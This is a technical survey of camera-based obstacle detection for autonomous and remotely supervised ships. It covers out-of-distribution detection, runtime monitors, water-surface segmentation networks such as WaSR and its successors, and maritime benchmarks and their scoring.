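# Detecting unknown obstacles and unfamiliar scenes with ship cameras

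## What a ship's camera system knows and what it can miss

Autonomous vessels, and vessels supervised from an operations centre on shore, use cameras to detect obstacles ahead. Software trained on example images lists the boats, buoys, swimmers and other obstacles in each video frame, and the navigation system uses that list to plan a course. The software is generally competent only on scenes similar to its training examples. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when its appearance or content is unlike the data a model learned from. OOD detection is the task of flagging such inputs, in this case while the vessel is under way.

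Ships use cameras alongside other sensors. Radar measures bearing and distance, and the automatic identification system (AIS) receives the name, position and course that other vessels broadcast. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) attributes the wide use of cameras to their good performance for the price and their easy installation.

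Ships need cameras to detect obstacles such as drifting shipping containers, which broadcast no signal and can float so low that echoes from waves hide them on radar. The World Shipping Council (2026), which represents container lines, estimates that ships lost 1,478 containers in 2025, out of about 280 million carried, up from 576 the year before. A single incident accounted for 640 of the 2025 losses. Since January 2026, international rules have required reports of every container lost or seen drifting. Some lost containers sink, but others float for a while with little more than an edge above the surface. Their rarity also makes them difficult for a learning system to recognize, because an ordinary collection of training images will probably include no drifting containers.

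### From pixels to boxes

An image reaches the software as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network passes the grid through a series of layers, each combining values from the one before. Early layers respond to edges and texture, later ones to larger patterns such as the outline of a hull. An object detector uses these internal values, called features, to compute rectangles (bounding boxes) and, for each box, a score for every class on its list. Liu and colleagues report that most detectors for ships follow one of two designs. YOLO predicts boxes at many closely spaced positions and at several scales. DETR starts from a limited set of candidate slots and fills each with at most one object. Many detectors then delete any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one.

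Many networks convert the raw class scores into confidences with the softmax function:

$$\sigma(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, and the sum runs over all classes. If a detector has three classes, boat, buoy and swimmer, raw scores of 4, 1 and 1 give confidences of 0.91 for boat and about 0.045 for each of the others. Raw scores of −4, −7 and −7 give the same confidences, because only the differences between scores matter, so weak evidence for every class can still produce a confident "boat". Some detectors reserve an output for background or score each class separately. The confidences for the listed classes then don't have to add up to 1, but the detector still has no label for an object outside the list.

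Finally, the detector discards every box whose confidence score falls below a threshold. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), engineers usually pick the threshold that gives the best average precision on test images of the known classes. Such a detector is called closed-set because it can name only the classes it was trained on. Training pushes it to find those classes and, just as strongly, to ignore everything else in the picture.

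### Three ways to fail on a container

A detector trained to ignore everything outside its known classes rightly ignores waves, but it may also ignore a container and draw no box around it. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) reports that, when a DETR-type detector was tested on everyday photographs, its confidence scores for known objects were well separated from those for the background, while its scores for unknown objects overlapped heavily with the background scores. An engineer who lowers the confidence threshold until the container is detected should therefore expect boxes on wave crests too.

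A wake is often longer and easier to pick out than the hull in front of it, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hull First, Wake Second* that vessel detectors rely on it. When they damped the wake signal, the detectors' average confidence in real vessels fell. This reliance is another problem for detecting drifting containers, which leave little or no wake. Much of the study's material is aerial photography, so the size of the effect from a ship's bridge is still unknown, though the mechanism doesn't require a view from above.

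If the detector does draw a box around an obstacle, it can only choose a label from its list, so it may label a floating container "boat". The vessel may well avoid the container anyway. *LaRS* (Žust, Perš and Kristan, 2023), a collection of labelled images from lakes, rivers and seas, ranks a wrong type as less serious than a missed obstacle, which is surely right for plain collision avoidance. But the wrong label can matter if the navigation system is designed to assume that a boat will keep a lookout or give way, since a container can't do either.

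Which of these errors occurs seems to depend on how closely the object resembles a known class. In tests on everyday photographs, Montoya and colleagues found that detectors located unknown objects more easily when they looked like a known class, but also more often mislabeled them as that class. The detectors more often missed objects that didn't resemble any known class. If the pattern carries over to water, a detector would tend to label a stray fishing float a "buoy" and miss a container awash.

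Open-set detectors add an "unknown" class, but they can still make either error. The method in *Beyond Proposals* (2026) makes overlapping boxes consistent in labelling an object as known or unknown. In some of its failure cases, the image region of an unknown object happened to favour a known class, so the method suppressed the correct "unknown" response and kept the wrong name.

The confidence score can also be misleading, even when the box fits the container perfectly. A detector is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten boxes marked 0.9 should be correct. That match is not guaranteed for objects outside the training data. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) tested a network trained to read handwritten digits on 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence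 of at least 0.95. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) identifies unknowns close to a known class as a neglected source of such errors. Confidence that is too low is also harmful, since a planner that weighs obstacles by confidence will treat a container marked 0.3 as probable spray.

### Appearance shift and novel objects

A container on a clear morning is a novel object, meaning that it belongs to none of the classes used in training. Fog around a familiar ferry causes an appearance shift, a change in how familiar things look. Other weather, light, sea state or the camera can also cause one. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses the standard technical names, semantic shift for new classes and covariate shift for changed appearance. An appearance shift changes the distribution of images, $p(x)$,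 but not the relation $p(y|x)$ between an image $x$ and its correct label $y$, so a ferry in fog is still a ferry. A novel object needs a label that the detector does not have.

Haze shows how much an appearance shift can do by itself. The standard model, which Liu and colleagues set out, is

$$g = f\,t + A(1-t)$$

where $f$ is the brightness of a point in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the haze and $t$ the share of light that gets through. On a scale from 0 to 1, take a dark hull at 0.1, the sea beside it at 0.3 and the haze at 0.9. In clear air hull and sea differ by 0.2. At $t = 0.2$ the hull appears at 0.74 and the sea at 0.78, a difference of 0.04. Nothing new has entered the scene, yet most of the edge between hull and water has gone.

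An unknown obstacle can appear in an unfamiliar scene, as with a container in fog at dusk. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar scenes as independent ways an image can differ from the training data.

The remedy depends on whether a familiar object's appearance has changed or the object belongs to a new class. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that image clean-up or a backup sensor can help with changed appearance, but the response to a new class should not count on getting a better prediction. Even with a sharper picture of the container, the system has no correct class to assign it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) stresses that remedies also vary within one kind of shift; droplets on the lens call for a wiper, fog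 for a lower speed. Some cases are hard to classify as either kind, and Ferreira and colleagues put known objects in unfamiliar states, such as an overturned truck, in a separate category. A capsized yacht would be the marine equivalent.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is not necessarily dangerous, and detectors also make mistakes on familiar inputs. A vessel can also encounter an OOD input while still inside its Operational Design Domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes being OOD from being outside the ODD because a rare object can belong to the ODD and still be missing, or nearly missing, from the training data.

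### Why water is a hard background

One traditional way to find objects in video is to model the background, subtract it from each frame and examine what remains. This works best when the background is still, but at sea it moves, and the survey *Video Processing from Electro-optical Sensors for Object Detection and Tracking* (2016) attributes much of the difficulty to waves and wakes. Water also reflects its surroundings, so the reflection of a pier has the pier's edges and colours. A flash of sun glitter is small, bright and brief, much like a distant float that catches the light.

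The camera moves with the ship. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a roll of five degrees raises one end of the horizon by about 84 pixels and lowers the other by as much, so a fixed rule about which rows of the image contain water fails. Liu and colleagues describe systems that steady the camera on a motorised mount and then use the visible horizon to correct the remaining motion, but fog can hide the horizon. The obstacle also heaves and drifts independently of the ship. In *Robust Perception and Navigation of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in Challenging Environments*, Jeong (2024) lists the combined motion of camera and obstacle among the main differences from work on land, along with much greater distances.

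A distant obstacle can cover very few pixels. Suppose the same 1,920-pixel image spans 60 degrees, and a 12-metre container lies broadside one kilometre ahead with half a metre of it above the water. The container would cover about 20 pixels by one, and a ship making 15 knots would reach it in a little over two minutes.

No fixed list of classes can cover everything that floats. Žust and colleagues label boats, row boats, paddle boards, buoys, swimmers, animals and floats separately, and put everything else into a class called "other". They think buoys, people and animals vary so much in appearance that the task is already close to anomaly detection. Piers and shorelines fit badly into boxes of any class, which is one reason to use water-surface segmentation, where every pixel is labelled as water, sky or obstacle. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025)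 add hazards that can be recognised only by knowing what an object means, such as a small flag that warns of divers below. They knew of no earlier work on anomalies in images from the onboard cameras of autonomous vessels, and much of the evidence on monitors comes from roads and everyday photographs.

### Where a monitor can act

A runtime monitor checks a model's inputs, internal signals or outputs during operation and can raise an alarm. It has to rely on indirect signs because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, there is no correct answer available at run time to compare with the detector's output. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) sorts monitors by whether those signs come from the image, the network's internal features or its outputs. With video, a monitor can also use the sequence of frames, and other sensors can provide a cross-check.

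A common tool for monitoring the image itself is the autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Engineers train it only on ordinary images, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, and a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image. Simpler image statistics can reveal a failing sensor or water on the lens. Ferreira and colleagues consider such statistics good at catching sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at catching new classes of object. The container above, for example, covers only 20 of some two million pixels, so it barely changes a measure of the whole picture. Image monitors also don't show where the particular detector is weak.

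Cheng and colleagues describe a method that monitors a network's internal features. It records which neurons in a chosen layer switch on for each training image. During operation, the monitor compares the current on-off pattern with the stored ones and flags the current pattern if it differs from every stored one in more than a set number of neurons. The choice of layer has a large effect on the result, and there is no settled guidance on how to make it.

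Checking the detector's outputs takes the least extra work, since the boxes, class labels and confidence scores are already available. But a monitor that uses only these outputs inherits the detector's overconfidence and has nothing to examine where the detector drew no box.

A monitor can check whether the detector's output is consistent across frames. A real object should not keep appearing and disappearing, so flickering bounding boxes suggest an error. This check is less reliable at sea, where waves can repeatedly hide a low-floating container.

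### From score to alarm to action

Most of these checks produce an anomaly score, a number that rises as an input, pixel or detection looks less like the training data. An alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold, often only if it does so in a set number of frames. The vessel should then respond, for example by slowing down, holding its position, steering around the spot or calling the operator. If it cannot stay within its limits, it enters a predefined fallback state. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors stop at the alarm. Christensen and colleagues, however, ran the whole chain in a harbour, from the alert through a short cautious manoeuvre to an operator taking over with a joystick.

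Every step takes time. A monitor that waits for more frames can rule out a passing glint, but if it waits ten seconds, a ship moving at 15 knots travels 77 metres.

A false alarm is an alarm when nothing relevant is new or wrong, as when sun glitter stops the ship. A missed novelty is a relevant new object or scene for which no alarm comes in time. A container that triggers an alarm only one second before impact is therefore a missed novelty. An unfamiliar seabird on the water is new but doesn't matter to a cargo ship, so the system doesn't fail if it raises no alarm. These outcomes are most naturally judged per encounter, meaning one continuous meeting with one object or condition, seen over many frames. A container in view for two minutes at ten frames a second appears in 1,200 frames, and a timely alarm on a handful of them is enough to catch it.

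## Finding obstacles by labelling the water

A closed-set detector has no class for a drifting container, but a vessel can avoid the container without identifying it, as long as its vision system can locate the open water. Water-surface segmentation labels every pixel in the image, so that anything interrupting the water can be treated as an obstacle, whether it is a buoy, a diver, a pier or a log.

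### A model that needs no catalogue of obstacles

Kristan, Sulić Kenk and colleagues (2015), in *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles*, developed an early version for a 2.2-metre unmanned boat in the port of Koper, Slovenia. They noticed that pictures from such a boat, however different, split into three bands: water at the bottom, sky at the top, and land, moored boats or haze in between. Their model describes each pixel by five numbers (two image coordinates and three colour values) and explains those numbers with four components:

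$$p(y_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \pi_{ik}\,\phi(y_i \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k) + \pi_{i4}\,\mathcal{U}$$

Here $y_i$ holds the five numbers for pixel $i$. Each band has its own Gaussian $\phi$, a bell curve with centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$. The constant $\mathcal{U}$ is the same for every pixel, whatever its colour, and the weights $\pi$ are the prior probabilities of the components at that pixel. A blue-grey pixel low in the picture fits the water Gaussian well. An orange pixel in the same place fits none of the Gaussians well, so the constant term dominates and the model labels the pixel an outlier.

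The software first shrinks the picture to 50 by 50 pixels, so fitting the model takes only about 10 milliseconds. The fit starts from a blend of the previous frame's fit and a rough fit to the new picture. In each of about three rounds, the software computes how probable each component is at each pixel, smooths the result across neighbouring pixels, and then re-estimates the centres and spreads from those probabilities.

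A pixel counts as water only if water is the most probable of the four components. Every other pixel is a potential obstacle, so the model needs no labelled examples of buoys or swimmers. It gets a rough estimate of the three bands from twenty hand-labelled pictures and re-estimates the colour of the water in each frame.

In ordinary conditions the model found 77% of the obstacles that counted in the test. But colour and position are crude evidence, and the model mistook glitter from a low sun and a strong reflection of the land for obstacles. Those errors waste time but are otherwise fairly safe. The model made a more dangerous error when it labelled part of a boat as water because the two looked so similar, although it corrected the mistake in later frames.

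Kristan and colleagues estimate that such corrections make the system much more reliable over several frames. If the system has a 77.2% chance of detecting an obstacle in each frame, its chance of detecting it at least once in three frames is $1-(1-0.772)^3$, or 98.8%. They acknowledge that this treats the frames as independent. A hull that matches the colour of the water in one frame will probably match it in the next, so the real figure for such an object must be lower.

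### WaSR: learned features and a horizon

Neural networks replaced colour with learned features, but networks designed for cars did not transfer well. In *A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface vehicles*, Bovcon and Kristan (2020) reported that these networks placed the water's edge poorly, mistook reflections and wakes for obstacles, and often missed small objects, even after training on maritime images. Their own network, WaSR, became the standard for several years. They trained it on MaSTr1325, a set of 1,325 pictures taken from a small unmanned boat, with every pixel labelled by hand.

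WaSR has an encoder, which turns the picture into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into labels. The encoder is ResNet-101, a widely used network of 101 layers, most of which slide small grids of weights across the picture and combine neighbouring values. Its deeper layers work at a coarser resolution. In the last two of its four blocks, the weights are spaced apart so that each feature draws on a wider area. A grey patch could be a hull, a wave or a reflection, and its surroundings help to distinguish them.

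The decoder recovers fine detail by combining these deep features with sharper ones from earlier in the encoder. It also receives a mask based on an estimate of the horizon. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) on the boat measures the boat's tilt, and software uses this to calculate where the horizon should cross the picture. The mask has a 1 for every pixel below that line and a 0 for every pixel above it. It indicates where water is likely, but the network's labels can differ from it, as they must when a pier stands below the horizon.

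The decoder has to balance this mask against hundreds of feature channels, each a grid of values for one learned pattern. It averages each channel over the picture, uses the averages to compute a weight for each channel, and scales the channel by that weight. A final block samples the area around each position at several spacings in parallel, and a softmax gives each position a probability of being water, sky or obstacle.

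Resolution limits what the network can find. WaSR takes in pictures of 512 by 384 pixels, computes its labels on a grid with a quarter as many cells in each direction, and then enlarges the result. In a 512 by 384 picture, the 12-metre container that covered 20 pixels by one at a kilometre covers only about five pixels by a quarter of a pixel. Bovcon and Kristan left obstacles smaller than 25 pixels in area out of their test because they considered them harmless at that resolution. The container would reach that area only at about 220 metres, a distance that a ship making 15 knots covers in 28 seconds. The cut-off is reasonable for a small boat in a harbour but much less so for a ship.

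### The water-obstacle separation loss

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. Most of WaSR's loss measures wrong labels, with extra weight on difficult pixels such as glitter. Bovcon and Kristan added a term that acts on the features near the end of the encoder, before the network has assigned any labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ws} = \frac{1}{N_C}\sum_{c=1}^{N_C}\frac{D_W^c}{D_O^c}, \qquad D_R^c = \frac{1}{N_R}\sum_{j\in R}(x_j^c-m^c)^2$$

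$W$ and $O$ are the sets of water and obstacle pixels in a picture, $R$ is either set, and $N_R$ is the number of pixels in it. $N_C$ is the number of channels. The feature of pixel $j$ in channel $c$ is $x_j^c$, and $m^c$ is the mean of that channel over the water pixels. $D_W^c$ is the average squared distance of the water pixels from $m^c$, and $D_O^c$ is that of the obstacle pixels from the same mean. The loss is the ratio of the two, averaged over the channels.

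Suppose three water pixels have the values 1, 2 and 3 in some channel, and two obstacle pixels have the values 4 and 6. The water mean is 2, and the average squared distance from it is 0.67 for water and 10 for obstacles, giving a ratio of 0.07. With obstacle values of 2.5 and 3.5, the ratio would be 0.53. Training lowers the ratio by drawing glitter, foam, reflections and plain blue water together and by moving obstacles away from all of them. The formula does not draw obstacles towards one another, so a buoy and a pier can differ from water in different ways, which suits a class whose members have little in common.

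The formula is less effective for small objects because it averages over all obstacle pixels in the picture. Suppose a pier covers 990 pixels, a float covers 10, and both have features equally far from the water's. If the float's features moved into the water cluster, the average in the denominator would fall by only 1%, so the rest of the loss has to keep the float distinct.

Even so, in tests on 28 video sequences, the term cut the number of obstacles WaSR missed from 2,168 to 151, out of 6,317. False detections hardly changed, with 710 without the term and 679 with it. WaSR's F1 score was 93.7, against 81.9 for the next best network. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are real, with recall, the share of real obstacles detected.

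The evidence for the horizon mask is less clear. When Bovcon and Kristan removed it, the average error in the water's edge grew from 9.6 to 11.2 pixels and missed obstacles rose to 374. But false detections fell to 296, and F1 rose slightly to 94.7. The mask helped most when the boat faced open water. In one such picture, the version without the mask put the water's edge far too high and misclassified an entire island. The F1 score is based on floating obstacles, so it doesn't capture that sort of mistake.

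### From mask to obstacle list

A navigation system can't plan a course from labelled pixels alone, so further software converts them into a water edge and a list of obstacles. Here is a miniature mask, with S for sky, O for obstacle and W for water:

```
S S S S S S S S
O O S S S S O O
W W W W W W W O
W W W W O W W W
W W W W W W W W
```

The software finds the largest connected area of water and treats it as the navigable surface. The top of this area is the water edge, which is in the third row for the first seven columns and the fourth row for the last. The software then looks for patches of obstacle inside the area. The single O in the fourth row is surrounded by water, so the software draws a box around it and adds it to the list of obstacles.

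If that O were one row higher, it would touch the sky, the water edge would dip beneath it, and the list would be empty. Kristan and colleagues show this happening with a diver. In one frame the estimated edge ran above the diver, who appeared on the list. In another it ran below, and the diver became part of the shoreline. The pixel labels were right in both frames. A planner that avoids everything beyond the water edge would be safe in either case, but a tracker that follows listed objects would lose the diver. Obstacles that stand close together can merge with the edge in the same way.

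The 2015 software lists any patch that isn't water, whereas WaSR's software lists only patches labelled as obstacles. If WaSR mistook a white hull for sky, the hull would leave a gap in the area labelled water but would not appear on the list.

### How far away is a pixel?

The position of an object's waterline in the picture also gives its distance. Suppose a camera is at height $h$ above flat water and looks at a point at range $d$. The line of sight slopes down by $h/d$, and a level camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels shows the point

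$$y = \frac{f\,h}{d}$$

pixels below the horizon. With $f = 1000$ and $h = 2$ metres, a waterline 8 pixels down is 250 metres away, and one 2 pixels down is 1,000 metres away. An error of a single pixel matters far more at long range:

| Pixels below horizon | Range | Range if read one pixel too low | Range if read one pixel too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 250 m | 222 m | 286 m |
| 4 | 500 m | 400 m | 667 m |
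| 2 | 1,000 m | 667 m | 2,000 m |

The tilt estimate has to be just as precise. An error of a tenth of a degree moves the calculated horizon (the camera's eye level) by 1.7 pixels, enough to make an object at 1,000 metres seem to be at about 530. The visible horizon is about 0.8 pixels lower for this camera because the Earth curves, so measuring from it also distorts long ranges. A higher camera makes these errors matter much less, because from a bridge 20 metres up, the waterline at 1,000 metres is 20 pixels below eye level.

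The same geometry makes the water edge very important for detection. If the software draws the edge three pixels below the horizon on an open sea, obstacles beyond 667 metres merge with the edge and are left off the obstacle list. Bovcon and Kristan calculate that WaSR's improvement of about three pixels over the next best network reduced the position error of obstacles near the horizon by several hundred metres. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still list small objects and false detections near the boundary between water and sky among the open problems.

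The 77% detection rate from 2015 describes obstacles very close to the boat. The camera was only 0.7 metres above the water and took pictures 640 pixels wide spanning about 55 degrees. The test left out obstacles within 24 pixels of the water edge, or 5% of the picture's height. When the edge is near the horizon, those 24 pixels cover all the water beyond about 18 metres. Detecting obstacles within that distance was enough for a boat with a top speed of 2.5 metres per second.

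### Recent frames, cheaper labels and smaller computers

Reflections remained a frequent cause of false detections. In *Temporal Context for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*, Žust and Kristan (2022) used several frames to tell reflections from real objects, since a reflection ripples with the surface while a real object keeps its shape. Their network, WaSR-T, passes the current frame and the five before it through the same encoder, then applies a convolution across time and space to combine features from all six frames within a small neighbourhood. It keeps the earlier features in memory, so it has to encode only the newest frame.

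On MODS, a benchmark of about 100 sequences from a small boat, this reduced false detections from 2,492 to 1,540 with almost no change in the number of obstacles found. Within 15 metres of the boat, false detections fell from 629 to 261. Žust and Kristan also added 153 training scenes with reflections, glitter and similar difficulties, which they report also improved the results. They dropped the horizon mask because it no longer helped.

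WaSR-T still performed poorly on thin objects, on small objects hidden in reflections, and in very still water, where reflections do not ripple. It also uses only five earlier frames, which cover half a second at the recordings' ten frames per second, so they can't help with a container that a swell hides for several seconds. An object awash might even be harder to recognise with this method, because water washing over it changes its appearance much as ripples change a reflection.

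Training data was also slow to produce, since labelling every pixel of one maritime picture takes about 20 minutes. Žust and Kristan (2022), in *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*, reduced this to about one minute. A person draws the water edge and puts boxes around floating obstacles, and the IMU supplies the horizon. Simple rules then determine the labels of many pixels. Water can't lie above the edge, sky can't lie below it, and obstacles below the edge can only be inside the boxes. If only one class remains possible for a pixel, it gets that label. Training at first ignores most of the other pixels.

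After this first round, the software computes an average feature for water, for sky, for the fixed obstacles and for each floating obstacle separately. It gives the unlabelled pixels soft labels according to which average they resemble most, and training continues on the completed pictures. WaSR trained this way scored an F1 of 94.9 on MODS, compared with 93.5 when trained with full labels. Within 15 metres, the scores were 93.7 and 88.6. Its outlines were slightly less exact, mostly in places that don't matter for navigation. Žust and Kristan suspect that the boxes and edges are closer to what navigation requires than pixel-perfect outlines. For rare obstacles, the labelling time saved could matter more than the higher score, because an operator who photographs a drifting container could add it to the training set in a minute.

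WaSR's size still limited its practical use, because it needs more memory than small onboard computers have. In *eWaSR*, Teršek, Žust and Kristan (2023) replaced the 101-layer encoder with an 18-layer one. This change alone lowered the overall F1 score only slightly, but it lowered the score within 15 metres by about ten points. They recovered nearly all of the loss by adding a light module that combines features from several depths of the encoder, and they simplified the decoder. The new network ran at 5.5 frames per second on a smart camera that draws about 7.5 watts, and its overall F1 on MODS was only half a point below WaSR's. eWaSR kept the horizon mask. Teršek and colleagues also found that the original WaSR gave the mask more weight in images where the horizon was hard to see, which is desirable in haze.

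### What has replaced them

General-purpose networks have since outperformed this family. Žust and colleagues trained 19 segmentation networks on LaRS, which is more varied and much harder than MODS. K-Net, a general-purpose network, reached an F1 of 73.4, compared with 61.6 for WaSR and 62.1 for WaSR-T. In *MULTIAQUA*, which presents a collection of maritime images from several kinds of sensor, Muhovič and Perš (2025) also conclude that general networks can now outperform specialised ones.

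By 2025 the best score on LaRS had risen to 84.7, according to *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (2025), a report on an annual competition. The winner, WaterFormer, combines two general components: Mask2Former, which proposes and labels whole regions rather than individual pixels, and DINOv2, an encoder that learned visual features from a very large collection of unlabelled photographs. WaterFormer also learned fixed and floating obstacles as separate classes and merged them afterwards. The organisers think this was probably why it won. But it processed only 1.7 frames per second on a powerful graphics card.

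Among networks that run on small computers, RSOS-Net scored 67.1 on LaRS in the 2025 competition, while a version of eWaSR scored 57.4. RSOS-Net ran at 85 frames per second, on a newer device than eWaSR's original one. The 2026 winner, DSOS-Net, scored slightly lower at 66.0, according to *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026), but it was better than RSOS-Net at finding the smallest obstacles.

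Specialised methods also still lead in panoptic segmentation, which outlines each floating obstacle separately and labels its type. There, the maritime method PanSR beat every entry in 2026. The winning entry, which used DINOv2's successor DINOv3, did better than PanSR at night, in fog and in heavy reflections, but found fewer small obstacles.

### Does it really find anything?

Researchers often describe water-surface segmentation as class-agnostic, meaning it finds obstacles whatever their type. Teršek and colleagues write that such models are excellent at detecting kinds of obstacles that were not in their training data. Some of this ability is to be expected, because the network only has to distinguish a container from water, without recognising what it is. The separation loss trains WaSR to make that distinction.

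The 2015 model had a constant term to account for pixels that fitted none of its bands. A network with three outputs has no such term, and its softmax divides all the probability among water, sky and obstacle. The network learns what counts as an obstacle from training examples, which in MaSTr1325 include swimmers, buoys, seagulls, ships and piers. It will label an unfamiliar object as an obstacle if the object's features are close to those of the examples, but as water, possibly with high confidence, if they are closer to the water's. Nothing in the output then marks the object as unusual. Per-pixel anomaly scores are one attempt to flag such objects.

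This mistake is likely with a container awash, because it is flat, wet and partly covered by foam. Large plain surfaces can also cause errors, and Teršek and colleagues show eWaSR failing on the flat sides of boats. Networks can miss even familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar images. Žust and Kristan trained WaSR on MaSTr1325 and tested it on recordings from Singapore, most of them made from the shore. It found 67% of the obstacles, compared with about 92% on MODS, which is much more like its training data. Weak-annotation training raised the Singapore figure only to 72%.

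Efforts to suppress false detections can cause a network to miss real obstacles. Each picture of glitter or foam labelled "water" trains the network to treat small bright patches as water, and some floats look much like those patches. In the 2025 competition, the runner-up, WSFormer, had the fewest false detections at small sizes but also found fewer obstacles overall.

Labels for small, distant obstacles are uncertain. Muhovič and Perš note that annotators can have difficulty spotting these obstacles in maritime images because they look like waves. If annotators label an obstacle as water, the network learns their mistake, and a test with similar labels will count the miss as correct. Žust and colleagues found and corrected about 3,600 errors in the labels of floating obstacles in LaRS, even though a professional company had drawn the labels.

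Researchers could test the class-agnostic claim directly by using the type labels in LaRS to remove one kind of obstacle, such as paddle boards, from the training pictures and then counting how many the network still finds. The experiments described here train and test on broadly the same kinds of obstacle, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a network would find a new kind.

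## How well water segmentation finds obstacles

A network can label 99% of a picture correctly and still miss a swimmer. The standard measure of segmentation, intersection over union (IoU), is the area that the network and the human annotators both assign to a class, divided by the area that either assigns to it. The average over water, sky and obstacle, called mIoU, hardly changes if the network misses a buoy of 100 pixels in a picture of more than a million, so tests for boats also count how many obstacles the network finds.

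### Counting obstacles

*MODS* (Bovcon, Muhovič and colleagues, 2021) uses 94 sequences recorded from a small boat off the Slovenian coast. Annotators drew a box around each floating obstacle in one frame per second. An obstacle of up to 250 pixels counts as found if the network labels at least half of its box as obstacle. For larger obstacles, the threshold depends on shape, so a sailing boat that fills 70% of its box needs only 35% of the box labelled. A patch labelled as obstacle on open water counts as a false detection if it matches no box.

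WaSR found 87.5% of the obstacles in this test and made 2.6 false detections per 100 images. ENet, a much smaller network, found 96.3% but made 42 false detections per 100 images. Bovcon and colleagues consider such a sensitive network safe but of no practical use, because the boat would keep stopping. Mask R-CNN, an object detector that also outlines what it finds, found only 41.7%.

MODS has a separate score for a danger zone that extends 15 metres from the boat, the distance the boat covers in ten seconds at 1.5 metres per second. WaSR found 92.1% of the obstacles in this zone and made 0.7 false detections per 100 images. At ten images per second, that averages one false detection every 14 seconds, although a single persistent reflection can cause many in a row, and difficult situations are overrepresented in the sequences. We can't learn much about ships from such a small zone, because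 a ship needs far more than 15 metres to stop and so has to find obstacles while they are still small in the picture.

### A harder test and a loophole

LaRS covers far more kinds of scene. Žust and colleagues collected its 4,006 labelled images from their own recordings, older datasets and public web videos, which they found with searches such as "polar kayaking". They also ran WaSR on footage and kept images on which it failed. Networks therefore probably score lower on LaRS than they would on an ordinary trip, and this selection may explain part of WaSR's poor result on LaRS.

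In LaRS an obstacle counts as found if the network labels more than 70% of its pixels as obstacle. Each connected patch of "obstacle" on open water is one false detection, however large it is, which creates a loophole. The dataset has about 5.2 floating obstacles per image. A network that labelled every pixel "obstacle" would find them all and make roughly one false detection per image, so its F1 score would be

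$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 5.2}{2 \times 5.2 + 1} \approx 0.91$$

The organisers of the Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) competition, who already used LaRS in *The 2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (2023), rank entries on $Q = F_1 \times \text{mIoU}$, which prevents a network from scoring well by labelling every pixel as an obstacle. Such a network would have an IoU of zero for water and sky, so its Q would be below 0.31. WaterFormer, the 2025 winner, scored 0.85.

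We can also use precision and recall to calculate how many false detections a network makes for every 100 real obstacles. The table gives these counts for entries reported in *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* and for entries in the 2026 competition, which Kiefer and colleagues describe. Q is in percent.

| Network | Competition | Found per 100 obstacles | False detections per 100 obstacles | Q |
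|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterFormer | 2025, any hardware | 88 | 20 | 83.2 |
| WSFormer | 2025, any hardware | 80 | 16 | 79.8 |
| RSOS-Net | 2025, small computer | 68 | 34 | 64.2 |
| DSOS-Net, final version | 2026, small computer | 70 | 42 | 61.9 |
| DSOS-Net, earlier version | 2026, small computer | 78 | 60 | 61.5 |
| PIDNet-S | 2026, small computer | 56 | 48 | 52.1 |

The two versions of DSOS-Net have almost the same Q but would behave quite differently on a boat. Yuan Feng, who developed the network, first trained it with obstacle pixels weighted three times as heavily as water and sky, then continued training with equal weights. The change removed about 18 false detections per 100 obstacles, but also about eight correct ones. A vessel that can easily slow down to check a detection might be better off with the earlier version, even though it ranks lower.

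### The cost of a small computer

The best networks that run on small computers miss about three obstacles in ten, while WaterFormer misses about one in eight. Part of the gap comes from picture size. Entries for small computers must accept pictures of 768 by 384 pixels, and shrinking a 1,920-pixel-wide picture to that width leaves an obstacle with 16% of its original pixels. The 2025 organisers think the fixed size is why these networks still do poorly on scenes full of small obstacles.

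These networks must also run with their numbers rounded to eight-bit integers, so one that scores well on a workstation may score badly on the boat. The team that came second in 2026 with PIDNet-S found that rounding cut the mIoU of two other networks, SegFormer and SegNeXt, by 67% to 82%. Without rounding, SegFormer had ranked second on LaRS in 2023, behind K-Net. The team chose PIDNet-S because its plain convolutions still work well after rounding.

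Design and training details also matter. A team that rebuilt RSOS-Net for the 2026 competition scored a Q of 46.4, while the network's original developers reached 63.6 with an encoder of the same size. The team lists three likely causes: it trained on only about a fifth as many examples, had to adapt a published design that used a smaller encoder, and followed a training procedure that differed in other ways.

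### Separating one obstacle from the next

A tracker needs to know where one boat ends and the next begins, which is what panoptic segmentation provides. The usual score is panoptic quality:

$$PQ = \frac{\sum_{(p,g)\in TP} \text{IoU}(p,g)}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}FP + \tfrac{1}{2}FN}$$

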